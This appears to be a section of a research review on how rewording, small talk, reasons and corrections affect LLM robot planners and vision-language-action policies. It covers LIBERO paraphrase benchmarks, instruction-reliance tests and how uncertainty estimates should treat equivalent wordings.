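In InteLiPlan, a program extracts object names from the person's request. The system then checks whether the camera can see each object and whether the arm can reach it, and adds the results to the planner's prompt. The sore back in wording (c) should cause no problem because it gives the camera nothing to look for. But a person might say, "I've lost my glasses, so could you fetch me the blue mug?" If the program extracted the glasses as well as the mug, the prompt would list the glasses as missing, and a missing object is one of the failures for which InteLiPlan asks a person for help. The robot could then ask about glasses that nobody wanted it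 to fetch. Ly and colleagues do not describe such a case, but it follows from the order in which their system processes a request.

Other systems have partial defences against small talk. Stoyanchev and colleagues filter out a remark such as "Hello there!" when it stands alone, but a gardening story in the same sentence as a command would still reach the planner. MobiAgent prompts its planner not to add actions unrelated to the goal, which presumably helps against small talk, though none of the team's three phrasings includes any.

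All of these planners were tested on requests that were mostly on topic. None of the experiments compares the same request with and without an unrelated remark, so they don't measure how often such remarks change a robot's plan.

### Reasons

A reason is harder to classify than small talk because it may or may not matter to the task. The sore back in wording (c) doesn't matter, but the sparks in (d) do. A reason can also change what counts as finishing the job. If the user says "Put the pie in the microwave" and adds "I'd like it warm", the robot must also switch the microwave on.

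One scenario in Wake and colleagues' study pairs a direct command, "Take the pie from the table and put it in the microwave", with a wording that states the purpose, "Heat up the pie using the microwave." The researchers' reference plan for both ends by switching the microwave on, although only the second wording asks for that. GPT-3.5 failed on both in every run, so the results don't show whether stating the purpose had an effect. But the example shows how a test designer could mistake useful information about purpose for a paraphrase, and then penalise a planner for doing exactly what the direct command requested.

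Including the reason for a request might help most when the original plan fails. If someone asks for a cola because they are thirsty and there is no cola, a planner given that reason could offer water. Without the reason, the request doesn't indicate whether another drink would do.

None of the planner tests described here adds a reason to a request while keeping the task and scene fixed. SayCan's crowd-sourced requests, InteLiPlan's conversational variants and Wake and colleagues' goal-style instructions all change other features at the same time. These studies therefore do not measure how much a reason by itself helps or harms a robot's plan.

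The missing experiment would be a simple comparison of the planner's performance on a command alone, the same command with an irrelevant reason, and the same command with an unrelated remark of equal length. Comparing the last two would show whether any drop in performance came from the reason itself or just from the extra words. Testing a separate set of ambiguous commands, each with and without a reason that resolves the ambiguity, would measure how much such reasons help.

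The number of requests is the main obstacle. Suppose a planner is right 95% of the time on plain commands and 90% of the time when a reason is added. To detect this difference with the customary 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of success, researchers need approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

requests for each wording, if the two groups of requests are independent. Using the same scenes for both wordings would usually reduce the number. Even so, groups of 15 or 50 requests can reveal only large effects.

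### Indirect requests

An indirect request states a result or a wish and leaves the listener to work out the action. General language models handle such requests clearly better than a fixed list of commands does. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that a planner helped a policy follow indirect instructions but not short, direct ones.

Wake and colleagues' GPT-3.5 study provides the most detailed comparison for a planner on its own. They wrote 14 kitchen scenarios, each with a direct instruction, such as "Turn on the TV", and one that stressed the outcome, such as "Let's watch TV", and ran each instruction five times. The direct instructions succeeded in 25 of 70 runs and the outcome-based ones in 28 of 70, which the researchers reasonably describe as consistent performance.

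The total conceals larger changes in both directions. Ten of the 14 scenarios had the same result under both wordings. In the other four, the number of successful runs out of five changed as follows:

| Direct instruction | Successes | Outcome-based instruction | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the condiment bottle from the bookshelf and put it on the table | 0 | Place the condiment bottle on the table | 5 |
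| Take the bread from the toaster and place it on the plate | 0 | Serve the toast on the table | 2 |
| Move the knife to another place on the table | 5 | Find another place for the knife | 3 |
| Move the plate to another place on the table | 5 | Reposition that plate | 3 |

The direct instructions are shortened here. The average can therefore be near zero even when the result on a particular task reverses completely. For example, someone who only asked for the condiment bottle would have thought one wording perfect and the other useless.

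The runs also became less repeatable. Although GPT-3.5 was at its most random setting, all five runs of each scenario had the same result under the direct wording. Under the outcome-based wording, three scenarios had both successes and failures. For the knife and the plate, this may be a sensible response to an ambiguous task, since "Find another place for the knife" doesn't say that the place has to be on the table. Five runs per wording are too few to be certain.

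The test prompts listed only the objects involved in each scenario, which made planning easier than it would be in a real kitchen. If the television is nearly the only object listed, the planner has little to work out from "Let's watch TV." In a full room, it would also have to identify which objects matter, and an indirect request gives it fewer clues.

A robot should respond to some indirect requests with a question. InteLiPlan classifies a request for "something to drink" as an ambiguous task and has the robot ask which drink the person wants. If the scene contained only one drink, asking would waste time, so whether the robot should act or ask depends on both the request and the scene. A test that scores only completed plans would count a sensible question as a failure.

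Indirect wording can even suggest the wrong plan. In a coffee supply problem, one of LLMFP's test questions asked what had led to the decision to use a certain supplier. To answer, the system had to calculate a plan *without* that supplier and compare the costs. It sometimes calculated a plan with the supplier instead, and Hao and colleagues concede that such questions confuse people as well. This type of question improved the most when they gave the system one worked example of each type, because the example showed a convention that the wording did not convey.

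### Earlier turns and corrections

To interpret a correction such as "not this one, use a different mug", the planner needs information about which mug the robot has, which other mugs are in view, and which steps remain. The same words can therefore require different plans at different times.

Stoyanchev and colleagues recorded 484 typed utterances directed at a simulated household robot. They gave language models each utterance with a description of its context: the objects that the person and robot had discussed, the visible and held objects, the previous plan, and how much of that plan the robot had completed. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini produced exactly the right sequence of actions for 67% of the utterances, and the open model Qwen3 did so for 59%. Utterances that arrived while a plan was still under way were particularly hard for both models.

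In one recorded exchange, the robot had picked up an egg and carried it to the counter when the user typed "actually take it to the pot". GPT-4.1 correctly interpreted "it" as the egg but failed to track the robot's state, so its new plan began with picking up the egg the robot was already holding. The user had to delete that step.

The scores probably understate how many plans would have worked. A plan counts as right only if every action and object matches the reference, so fetching the second of two potatoes is an error even if either would do. The researchers checked only about a quarter of the references by hand. The rest are plans that GPT-4.1 wrote and the user accepted, and a different plan that works equally well would be marked wrong.

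Relevant examples in the prompt helped more than numerous ones. For each new utterance, the system retrieved previous utterances together with their correct plans, ranked by

similarity = objects + previous plans + utterances + 100 × context type.

Each term measures one kind of similarity between the new case and a stored one. The context type records whether the robot was partway through a plan and how its last command ended. Because this term has a weight of 100, an interruption is nearly always matched with other interruptions, even if their wording differs. Five examples chosen this way gave higher accuracy than 40 chosen at random. When someone corrects the robot, the situation appears to be at least as useful a guide as the words they use, although the experiment varied both at once.

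Follow-up messages can also repair a plan. In the GPT-3.5 study, a program checked each plan and sent the model a description of any errors. All 14 scenarios eventually succeeded, five without feedback, seven after one message, one after two, and one after three. The program had access to the simulator's rules and could identify the faulty step. A person who says "no, not like that" provides much less information, so the result is an upper estimate of what ordinary feedback would achieve.

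### Whose words the tests use

Most of these requests came from people who knew how the robot worked or from a language model. LLMFP's paraphrased descriptions were machine-written. Wake and colleagues used ChatGPT to suggest scenarios, then selected the ones VirtualHome could carry out.

The household dialogues are more natural in form, but the four speakers co-wrote the study. Before the recordings, each of them completed ten tasks by typing commands directly in the robot's programming interface. They had therefore learned which actions the robot could perform and how finely it divided a task. A new owner, without that knowledge, might ask for things the robot cannot do, or use one word for what it treats as three separate actions.

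The dialogues also cannot show how often people interrupt unprompted, because the researchers encouraged the speakers to interrupt. A plan was in progress for 127 of the 484 utterances (26%). The system paused after every action and invited another command, so nobody had to interrupt while the arm was moving. Typing also removes the hesitations and false starts of speech.

SayCan's crowd-sourced requests and the phrases that Watts and Cui collected from acquaintances are closer to how untrained users speak. But the acquaintances saw only successful tasks, so they had no reason to correct the robot or refer to something they had said earlier. Neither collection contains a conversation in which an untrained person makes a request, sees the robot misunderstand it and rephrases it.

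## How much rewording costs policies trained on robot data

A policy fine-tuned on one string per task is the clearest case of a wording shift. Every demonstration of a task uses the same words, so the training data does not show which of them matter. The policy may come to depend on the verb, an object's name, the word order or a capital letter, and its training loss could be equally low in each case. A test that repeats the training string cannot show which of these the policy depends on either. However, the effect of rewording is unusually easy to isolate here, because the training strings are known and a simulator can change only the words while keeping the scene and starting position the same.

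In published results on LIBERO, replacing the canonical instruction with a paraphrase lowers success rates by anywhere from no measurable amount to more than 50 percentage points. Some of this spread comes from differences between the policies, but much of it comes from which tasks the researchers chose and which words they changed.

### An early test with VIMA

VIMA is an older policy whose prompts combine text with pictures of the objects. The text follows a fixed pattern of action, object and destination, as in "Put the red swirl block into the purple container". In *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reworded such prompts in four ways and ran each version on 150 simulated scenarios per task. Simple rewordings changed the sentence structure, and extensions used more words for the same request. Of the other two kinds,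 one replaced adjectives with synonyms and the other replaced nouns. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Original | Simple | Extension | Adjectives | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual manipulation | 98.7 | 76.7 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Scene understanding | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 90.7 |
| Sweep without exceeding | 94.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| Pick in order, then restore | 48.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |

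The extensions come closest to conversational requests. They lowered success by 33 points on the first task and 39 on the last, but by only 5 or 6 on the other two. Wu and colleagues suggest that the text matters most when it must identify an object by its description or give the order of several steps.

The last row, however, is poor evidence about paraphrases. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge whether each reworded prompt kept the original's information. On that task, the average score was 0.12 for extensions and 0.06 for simple rewordings, where 1 would mean that every prompt kept the information. They note that rewordings of sequential tasks tended to omit crucial steps, and a robot is unlikely to perform a step missing from its instructions. But the judge may have been too strict, since it gave noun synonyms on the first task an average of 0.09 and VIMA still succeeded on two thirds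 of them.

### The same episodes with a different sentence

Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in October 2026. LIBERO has four standard suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The main experiment used Spatial, where the scene contains two black bowls and the instruction identifies one of them by its position. The original OpenVLA (base OpenVLA) made two attempts from each of 250 starting states, one with the instruction as worded in training and one with a paraphrase that stayed the same throughout the episode. Because the starting states matched, differences in scene difficulty could not explain the result.

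Success fell from 85.6% (214 of 250 episodes) to 47.6% (119 of 250). The 95% interval for the loss is 31 to 45 percentage points. An accidental repeat of the baseline changed the score by 2 points, so run-to-run noise is far too small to explain the drop.

That figure is for a mixed set of paraphrases. Separate runs, also of 250 episodes each, give the cost by type:

| Kind of rewording | Change in success, points |
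|---|---|
| Individual words replaced | −14.8 |
| Sentence rearranged | −48.0 |
| Typing errors and changed capitals | −28.8 |
| Polite frames and filler openers | −28.0 |

Rearranging a sentence thus reduced performance about three times as much as replacing words in it. But the language model that wrote the paraphrases had instructions to preserve every object, attribute and spatial relation, so its word replacements were milder than a user's might be. Typing errors and conversational padding reduced performance by about the same amount, which is a little surprising because a typing error changes a few letters, while padding adds whole phrases. Neither set isolates one kind of change, since some of the misspelled items are also reworded and some of the padded ones also rearrange the sentence.

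Two stronger policies lost much less than base OpenVLA, which lost between 15.6 and 38.0 points on every suite when instructions were paraphrased. OpenVLA-OFT, which uses the same backbone and the same demonstrations, had only one loss distinguishable from zero, 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal. π0.5, from another model family, also had only one, 7.2 points on the same suite. Unlike base OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT has a wrist camera and receives the arm's joint readings, so the comparison can't establish which improvement reduced the losses.

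### The wrong-instruction test

On three of the four suites, rewording had no clear effect on either of the stronger policies. They might respond correctly to the paraphrases, or they might not be using the instruction at all. In either case, rewording would barely change their performance.

Li and colleagues separate the two explanations as follows:

1. The policy attempts a task with that task's own training instruction. Call its success rate C.
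2. From the same starting states, it attempts the task again with the training instruction of a different task in the same suite.
3. The success check does not change. An episode counts only if the robot completes the original task, in spite of the wrong instruction. Call this rate W.
4. The policy's instruction reliance is (C − W) / C, the share of its success that is lost under the wrong instruction.

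On LIBERO-Spatial, base OpenVLA completed the original task 85.6% of the time with the correct instruction and 2.4% of the time with a wrong one. Its reliance on the instruction, the share of its success rate lost when the instruction was wrong, was therefore 97%. OpenVLA-OFT's reliance was 2% on LIBERO-Object and 100% on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Object, where the robot has to fetch a named grocery item, it still fetched the original item 96% of the time when the instruction named a different one. On LIBERO-Goal, it never completed the original task under a wrong instruction.

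Differences between the suites explain most of this. LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, the arrangement of the scene also identifies the task, so a policy that has memorised the ten arrangements doesn't need the instruction. Reliance also depends on the policy. Base OpenVLA had a reliance of at least 97% on every suite, while π0.5 had 27% on Spatial, 67% on Object, 100% on Goal and 39% on Long.

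The wrong instruction is a fluent sentence from the fine-tuning data. This is an advantage over deleting the instruction, because a policy might rely on the scene when the text is missing and still follow a proper sentence when it gets one. But a wrong instruction can send the robot to the wrong object when the policy might have done better with no instruction, so the reliance figure is an upper bound. On Long, none of the substituted instructions could be carried out in the scene, so the figure there describes what a policy does with an impossible request.

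Another experiment supports the interpretation for LIBERO-Goal. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) also swapped instructions between LIBERO-Goal tasks, but recorded whether the robot completed the requested task as well as the original one. Every policy they tested completed the requested task in 76% to 99% of episodes and the original task in none. They failed the original task because they were following the new instruction.

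Reliance also limits how large a paraphrase cost can be. If a paraphrase is no worse for the policy than another task's instruction, then

largest possible cost = C − W = reliance × C.

On Object, OpenVLA-OFT could lose about two points at most, however badly it handled rewording, so a flat result on that suite is almost no evidence about language. Dividing the measured drop by C − W gives a fairer comparison. For base OpenVLA, the result is 46% on Spatial (38.0 / 83.2) and 48% on Goal. On Goal, it is 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and 7% for π0.5. These stronger policies do use the instruction there, and they handle most of these paraphrases.

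A policy can rely heavily on the instruction without scoring lower when the instruction is reworded, though. π0.5 depended on the instruction for 67% of its success on Object, but it scored one point higher with paraphrases than with the original wording.

### Why three LIBERO benchmarks seem to disagree

Three extensions of LIBERO suggest quite different things about how policies respond to rewording. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven conditions, including the camera angle, the lighting and the language. Rewritten instructions lowered success by an average of 25 points across ten models, the second-smallest effect of the seven, and they conclude that the models largely ignore language. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* similarly describes high-scoring models as having a "spurious invariance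 to semantic changes".

Losses varied widely around the average. Under the rewritten instructions, OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 percentage points and base OpenVLA lost 49.7, falling from 76.5% to 26.8%. At least for base OpenVLA, the wording clearly affected behavior.

Fei and colleagues based their conclusion on two further tests. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on the Object suite. When they changed both the instruction and the success check to a new target in the same scene (for example, tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup), its success rate dropped nearly to zero, and recordings showed the robot still tending to go for the original item. Both results fit the 2% reliance that Li and colleagues measured on Object, but they do not carry over to LIBERO-Goal. Fei and colleagues mention a significant decline from blank instructions only on the Long suite.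 This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Goal, where a policy cannot determine which of its ten tasks to do without an instruction.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed objects, starting positions, instructions and environments. Later papers give conflicting summaries of the language result. According to Watts and Cui, neither paraphrases nor nonsensical instructions reduced accuracy, because the policy repeated a memorised movement regardless. Li and colleagues instead cite the benchmark as evidence that performance collapses under minimal rewording. The benchmark's best-known figure, reported on the *LIBERO PRO Webpage*, is a fall in success from over 90% to 0.0% in a "generalized setting". That figure doesn't resolve the conflict or isolate the effect of paraphrasing, because the benchmark changes much more than wording, and Ide and colleagues associate the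 near-collapse with moved objects. If Watts and Cui's summary is right, the language result is another case of a policy relying little on its instructions.

LIBERO-Para, from Kim and colleagues, is built entirely on LIBERO-Goal, the suite where policies rely most on the instruction. Seven policy configurations lost between 22.8 and 51.9 points when instructions were reworded. The same checkpoint can therefore seem indifferent to language on a benchmark that mixes suites, yet depend on it heavily and misread it often on one restricted to LIBERO-Goal.

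On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell 10.4 points with Li and colleagues' paraphrases and 33.2 points with LIBERO-Para's, probably because Li and colleagues kept all the object names, whereas most of LIBERO-Para changes the phrase that refers to the object. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that 870 of LIBERO-Para's 4,092 items change only the wording of the action, 259 change only the object, and 2,963 change both. When LIBERO-Para kept the object's name, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 90.0%, which is 7.9 points below its score with the canonical instructions and close to the 10.4-point drop with Li and colleagues' paraphrases. When a synonym replaced the object's name, the success rate was 41.7%.

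### What goes wrong when the object has another name

Kim and colleagues found that replacing the object's name with a synonym lowered success by 19.8 to 51.0 points in all seven configurations they tested, not just in OpenVLA-OFT. Indirect wording also lowered success, which averaged 82.7% across the models when the action kept its original wording and about 48% when the instruction became a question or a hint, such as "The stove is still off". Success was lowest, at 30.4%, when a hint was combined with a renamed object. Some of that loss may reflect task ambiguity.

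To classify the robot's failures, Kim and colleagues compared the path of its gripper in each failed episode with the average path in successful ones. They used dynamic time warping, a distance measure that allows for differences in speed. If a failed path was no further from the average than the most distant successful path, they counted it as a failure of execution, such as a slightly missed grasp. They counted the rest, between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures, as failures to identify the task.

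So the arm usually went somewhere else entirely. This fits with the policy having picked the wrong task, but the measure cannot distinguish a robot that confidently opens the wrong drawer from one that moves aimlessly, and these are quite different problems for a person standing next to it.

Kim and colleagues also tested two possible explanations for the weakness. One version of OpenVLA-OFT had learned four times as many tasks as another, and the two lost 32.4 and 33.2 points, so a greater variety of tasks did not help with new wordings of tasks the policy had already learned. They also froze the vision-language part of π0.5 during fine-tuning, which might have preserved its general knowledge of English, but success with the canonical instructions dropped from 97.6% to 78.6%, and the loss from paraphrasing rose from 26.2 to 39.5 points. Preserving the language model's knowledge is evidently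 not enough if the part that produces movements hasn't learned to use it.

### Extra words that change nothing

A conversational request often leaves the command intact and adds other words around it. A flaw in LIBERO-Plus led to a test of how such added words affect policies. The benchmark appends technical settings to the instructions of 84.7% of its 10,030 task variants, so a policy may receive a command about alphabet soup followed by "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Ide and colleagues removed these settings and reran ten policies, but left unchanged the variants that deliberately reword the instruction.

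The repair raised the success rate of SmolVLA, a small open policy, by 17.7 to 40.8 points depending on the suite. A version of SmolVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data gained 28.4 to 51.7 points. None of the other eight policies' success rates changed by more than 8.2 points. The repair also reversed a ranking on the Object variants, where the policy π0 led the fine-tuned SmolVLA by 36.5 points before the repair and trailed it by 12.4 points afterwards.

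For those two policies, stray text caused part of the sensitivity that LIBERO-Plus attributes to cameras or lighting. Base OpenVLA was not among the ten, but ordinary paraphrases lower its performance so much that stray text might also explain some of its 72-point loss under changed lighting.

The numbers and technical terms were not essential to the effect. Most of the loss returned when Ide and colleagues replaced them with an equal count of neutral English words, which named no object, direction or action. On a subset of the Object variants, the fine-tuned SmolVLA had a success rate of 10.0% with the original text, 62.3% after the repair and 11.3% with the neutral words.

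Adding two neutral words to the standard LIBERO-Object instructions lowered the fine-tuned SmolVLA's score by 76.0 points and the ordinary SmolVLA's by 31.8. The other six policies in this test changed by at most 4.5 points on average when the two words were drawn at random from a list of 200. Adding thirty-two neutral words reduced the scores of both SmolVLA versions to almost zero and lowered π0.5's by 16.4 points, while the remaining five policies stayed within 5.8 points of their normal scores.

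These results come closest to testing the gardening remark in wording (c), and they are mildly reassuring for most policies. However, the limitation described above applies, because OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed its instruction on LIBERO-Object, and extra words can't distract a policy from a command it isn't using. The two SmolVLA versions also lost 61.6 and 51.2 points on LIBERO-Goal when two words were added, even though both followed instructions correctly when the task was switched. Following instructions and tolerating irrelevant words are evidently separate abilities. The added words were also neutral and didn't form a sentence, whereas a remark like "my back is sore" could suggest an action of its own.

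LIBERO-Plus includes instructions rewritten to be longer and more conversational, with irrelevant context. But the language score in its comparison of ten models combines these with instructions that describe objects indirectly or need more reasoning, so it doesn't show how much the conversational rewrites alone lower performance.

### Single edits and the best phrasing

Averages over paraphrase types can make the effect of wording look more regular than it is. Watts and Cui looked for single-edit swings, pairs of instructions that differ by one change but have significantly different success rates. The failure of π0.5 on "hot plate" comes from one such pair. In another, "fire up the stove" worked every time, while the plainer "turn on the stove" worked only 6% of the time.

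A few edits changed different policies' success in the same direction. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's success by 19 points and π0.5's by 56. The effects of other edits depended on the task. Describing the eggplant as purple raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another, so there is no simple advice to give users about adding colours.

Without a correction for multiple tests, a single moderate swing could be due to chance, but the fall from 100% to 2% for "hot plate", which Watts and Cui measured over 50 layouts, is too large to doubt for that reason. Because a language model proposed the pairs after seeing the scores of many phrasings, the list of swings is weak evidence of how often a user would run into such effects, though it is good evidence of how large the effect of one word can be.

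Deliberately convoluted instructions sharply reduced success only on tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data. On ten of these tasks, the success rate fell from 97% with the canonical wording to 47%. On 18 other LIBERO tasks, the success rates with canonical, natural and convoluted wordings were statistically indistinguishable, at 52%, 50% and 48%. Watts and Cui take this as a sign that the policy attends to language only where it has been trained to.

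That is plausible and would match the low reliance on language in some suites, but their own search for better phrasings complicates it. In each of three rounds, a vision-language model proposed 16 rephrasings of a task, the policy attempted the task under each one, and the scores guided the next round. The best phrase was then measured separately. On the 18 unfamiliar tasks, the policy scored 66% with the best phrases and 52% with the canonical instructions. Wording can therefore affect these tasks, even though ordinary rephrasing made no difference on average. Giving the policy wrong instructions on the same tasks would show how much its success depends on language.

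The search's most striking result was with π0, on simulated versions of tasks for a real robot arm. Five of the 12 test tasks used only nouns from the policy's training language, and seven included other nouns. Success on the two groups differed by 21 points with canonical instructions and by 3 points with the best phrase for each task. Choosing phrases by their scores can inflate the results, so Watts and Cui also tested the chosen phrases on layouts that weren't used to select them, and found the same improvement.

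They conclude that much of what looks like a failure to generalise to new tasks is caused by phrasing. The evidence for this is good for π0 on these 12 tasks but much weaker for π0.5 on LIBERO, where the best phrases reached 99% on familiar tasks and 66% on unfamiliar ones. The gap shrank only from 45 points to 33, even though the familiar tasks had almost no room to improve, so most of the difficulty there has some other source. Searching for the best phrases also takes dozens of trial runs for every task, which a person instructing a robot will not do, so the search is better understood as a way to measure how much poor wording lowers the success rate.

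### Newer policies on the same paraphrases

Policies released since OpenVLA score close to the maximum on standard LIBERO, but not when its instructions are paraphrased. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six released systems three times each in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, using the checkpoints available in July 2026. Two of the systems, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will look. The table gives success rates in percent.

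| System | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, language only | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 89.0 | 75.7 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 83.9 | 74.3 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 86.0 | 71.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 89.1 | 70.5 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 67.0 | 51.2 |

The standard scores are within 1.6 points of each other, but the LIBERO-Para scores differ by up to 31 points. For example, FastWAM and UnifoLM-VLA-0 have almost the same standard score, but one fails on about half of the reworded commands and the other on fewer than a fifth.

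Wang and colleagues consider only the results for GR00T-N1.7, π0.5 and FastWAM strictly comparable, because only those tests followed the official procedure closely enough. Those three models' LIBERO-Para scores still span 23 points. The scores for π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are within half a point of those Kim and colleagues had measured, which gives some reassurance about the provisional rows as well.

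The systems rank differently on the two language tests. Cosmos Policy comes second on the LIBERO-Plus rewordings and fifth on LIBERO-Para, and scores on LIBERO-Plus are 13.5 points higher on average. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the two benchmarks construct their rewordings. The choice of suites probably contributes too, since LIBERO-Plus, unlike LIBERO-Para, includes scenes from which the task can be inferred without the instruction. Testing all six systems with wrong instructions would help separate the two causes.

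### Where the evidence runs out

These losses in performance were all measured in simulation. Kim and colleagues point to differences in image quality, physics and sensor noise, any of which could change the result on a physical robot. For language, the scene may matter more. A home contains many objects and allows many tasks at once, so its layout seldom reveals what the person wants. LIBERO-Goal is similar in this way, so an average over all LIBERO suites probably makes policies look more tolerant of rewording than they would be in a kitchen. But policies trained on more varied language may depend less on exact wording than a checkpoint that has seen only ten instructions. The tests did not include π0.7 or Google's Gemini Robotics policies, so the LIBERO figures are not estimates of how much rewording would affect them.

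Most of the paraphrases are also machine-written. Li and colleagues used only paraphrases from one company's models, and they regard human-written phrasings as the stronger test.

Watts and Cui tested a version of π0 that had already trained on rephrased instructions. On the 12 test tasks, it succeeded in 36.1% of trials with canonical instructions, 26.0% with natural-sounding requests from a language model, 24.5% with deliberately convoluted ones and 23.0% with requests that people had written. People's ordinary wording was about as hard for the policy as the convoluted wording. The 13-point gap between canonical and human requests is uncertain because each task had only one canonical instruction. The policy did three points worse on human requests than on the natural-sounding machine-written ones, so the results give no reason to think that machine-written requests exaggerate the effect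 of rewording.

The paraphrases are nearly all in English. *When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into ten languages and found that success fell by 30–50% when the instructions weren't in English. The effect varied within a task, and some steps depended strongly on the language. Speech would add recognition errors, which the typing errors tested by Li and colleagues only roughly approximate. The tests also keep the same instruction for the whole episode, so none includes a correction.

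## What an uncertainty estimate should do when only the wording changes

If someone rewords a request to put the plastic bowl in the microwave, they still want the same thing, which suggests that the robot's uncertainty about the goal should not change. But the robot may now be far more likely to fail, which suggests that its uncertainty about succeeding should rise. A system that combines both uncertainties into one number will ask unnecessary questions and fail to ask useful ones.

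### The argument for invariance

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make the case for a steady estimate, using language models that answer factual questions. Their argument has two premises:

1. Confidence concerns the world. A model doesn't know which of many possible worlds is the real one, and its confidence in an answer is the total probability of the worlds in which that answer is correct.
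2. Equivalent wordings ask the same thing about the same world, so an answer that is correct for one wording is correct for the other.

It follows that the confidence must be equal. Matta and colleagues call this prompt semantic invariance. If x and x′ are equivalent prompts, y is an answer and ĉ is the confidence that an estimator gives, then

ĉ(x, y) = ĉ(x′, y).

Estimates that change when only the wording changes can guarantee a loss for someone who bets with them. Suppose an estimator gives "Paris" 90% under one wording of a question and 60% under another, and someone uses these figures as prices for a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is Paris. Anyone else can buy the ticket for 60 cents, sell it back for 90 and keep 30 cents, whatever the right answer is.

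The first premise holds for trivia questions, since the capital of France does not depend on how anyone asks about it. The second is harder to meet in practice, as suggested by the third of Li and colleagues' paraphrases that were rejected. The conclusion is almost a matter of definition. Matta and colleagues define confidence over groups of equivalent prompts instead of individual strings, and they present it as an ideal to compare real estimators with. Whether a robot needs that kind of confidence is still an open question.

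An uncertainty estimate can also be invariant to wording and still be useless. When Matta and colleagues gave a language model 1,500 facts in two wordings each, its self-reported confidence differed between wordings by only 0.025 on average, compared with 0.163 for an estimator based on how often 16 sampled answers agreed. But the steadier estimators assigned near-certainty to most answers, right or wrong, so they had little room to vary. An estimator that always output the model's overall accuracy would be invariant, and calibrated on average, but it could never help a robot decide when to ask.

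Their test also departs from their definition, which holds the answer fixed. It compares the confidence in whichever answer is strongest under each wording, so a model that answered "Paris" 80% of the time under one wording and "Lyon" 80% under the other would get a perfect score. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing only wordings that lead to equivalent answers. It also requires confidence to change when the meaning of the answer does. Most of the ten estimators it tested on question answering were steady under rewording but poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings. A robot's estimator with that weakness might give the metal bowl nearly the same confidence as the plastic one.

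### The objection from robots that fail on a paraphrase

The first premise is harder to apply when the output is a movement. Whether "the person wants the plastic bowl" is true does not depend on the robot. Whether "the plastic bowl will end up in the microwave" is true depends partly on the robot and the sentence it received. For example, π0.5 succeeds 100% of the time on "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time on "switch on the hot plate". Since the two sentences set off different events, it is coherent to assign those events different probabilities.

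A forecast that ignored the wording would be badly wrong about at least one of these commands. If each came up half the time, the best single figure would be 51%. Oddly, that forecast would be calibrated. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define calibration for robot policies as

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c,

where Y is 1 if the robot succeeds and C is its reported confidence. Among the trials with 51% confidence, 51% would indeed succeed. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, exposes the problem. It would be 0.25 for the single figure, no better than forecasting 50% for everything, and 0.01 for separate forecasts of 100% and 2%.

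Zollo and Zemel nevertheless treat the wording as a "latent nuisance variable" and average a policy's confidence over 20 rephrasings. This is a sensible way to reduce noise if the policy handles all the wordings about equally well, but otherwise the average hides differences that the forecast should reveal. Their robots always executed the original instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how the average would do when the robot acts on a user's own paraphrase.

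Developers also can't assume that a policy's raw confidence will drop for the wordings it handles badly. Li and colleagues gave base OpenVLA its training instruction and three paraphrases at each step, and compared its confidence in the four resulting actions. The action from the training instruction had the highest confidence in only 37% of decisions, compared with 25% expected by chance, even though the policy performs far worse with paraphrases.

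### Two estimates instead of one

The conflict disappears if the robot keeps two estimates. The first is of task ambiguity. With e for the scene, ℓ for the instruction and g for the goal, let

u = 1 − the largest value of p(g | e, ℓ),

which is the chance that the most plausible reading is not what the person wants. Two paraphrases have the same p(g | e, ℓ) by definition, so u must be the same for both.

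The second estimate is the chance that this system succeeds when given this exact wording. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for VLA policies as the probability that the current attempt will eventually succeed, given the instruction and the observations so far. It depends on the deployed policy as much as on the task, and it may differ between paraphrases. If f is the chance that the robot fails when the most plausible reading is right, the robot's total chance of failure is u + (1 − u) × f.

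A single uncertainty signal is unlikely to capture both doubt about what an instruction means and doubt about whether the plan will work. In question answering, *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) separates doubt about what a question means from doubt about its answer. Its experiments suggest that a language model's answer probabilities help somewhat with doubt about the answer but cannot detect doubt about the meaning. For robots, *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) trains a network to predict both whether a task is ambiguous and whether its steps will succeed.

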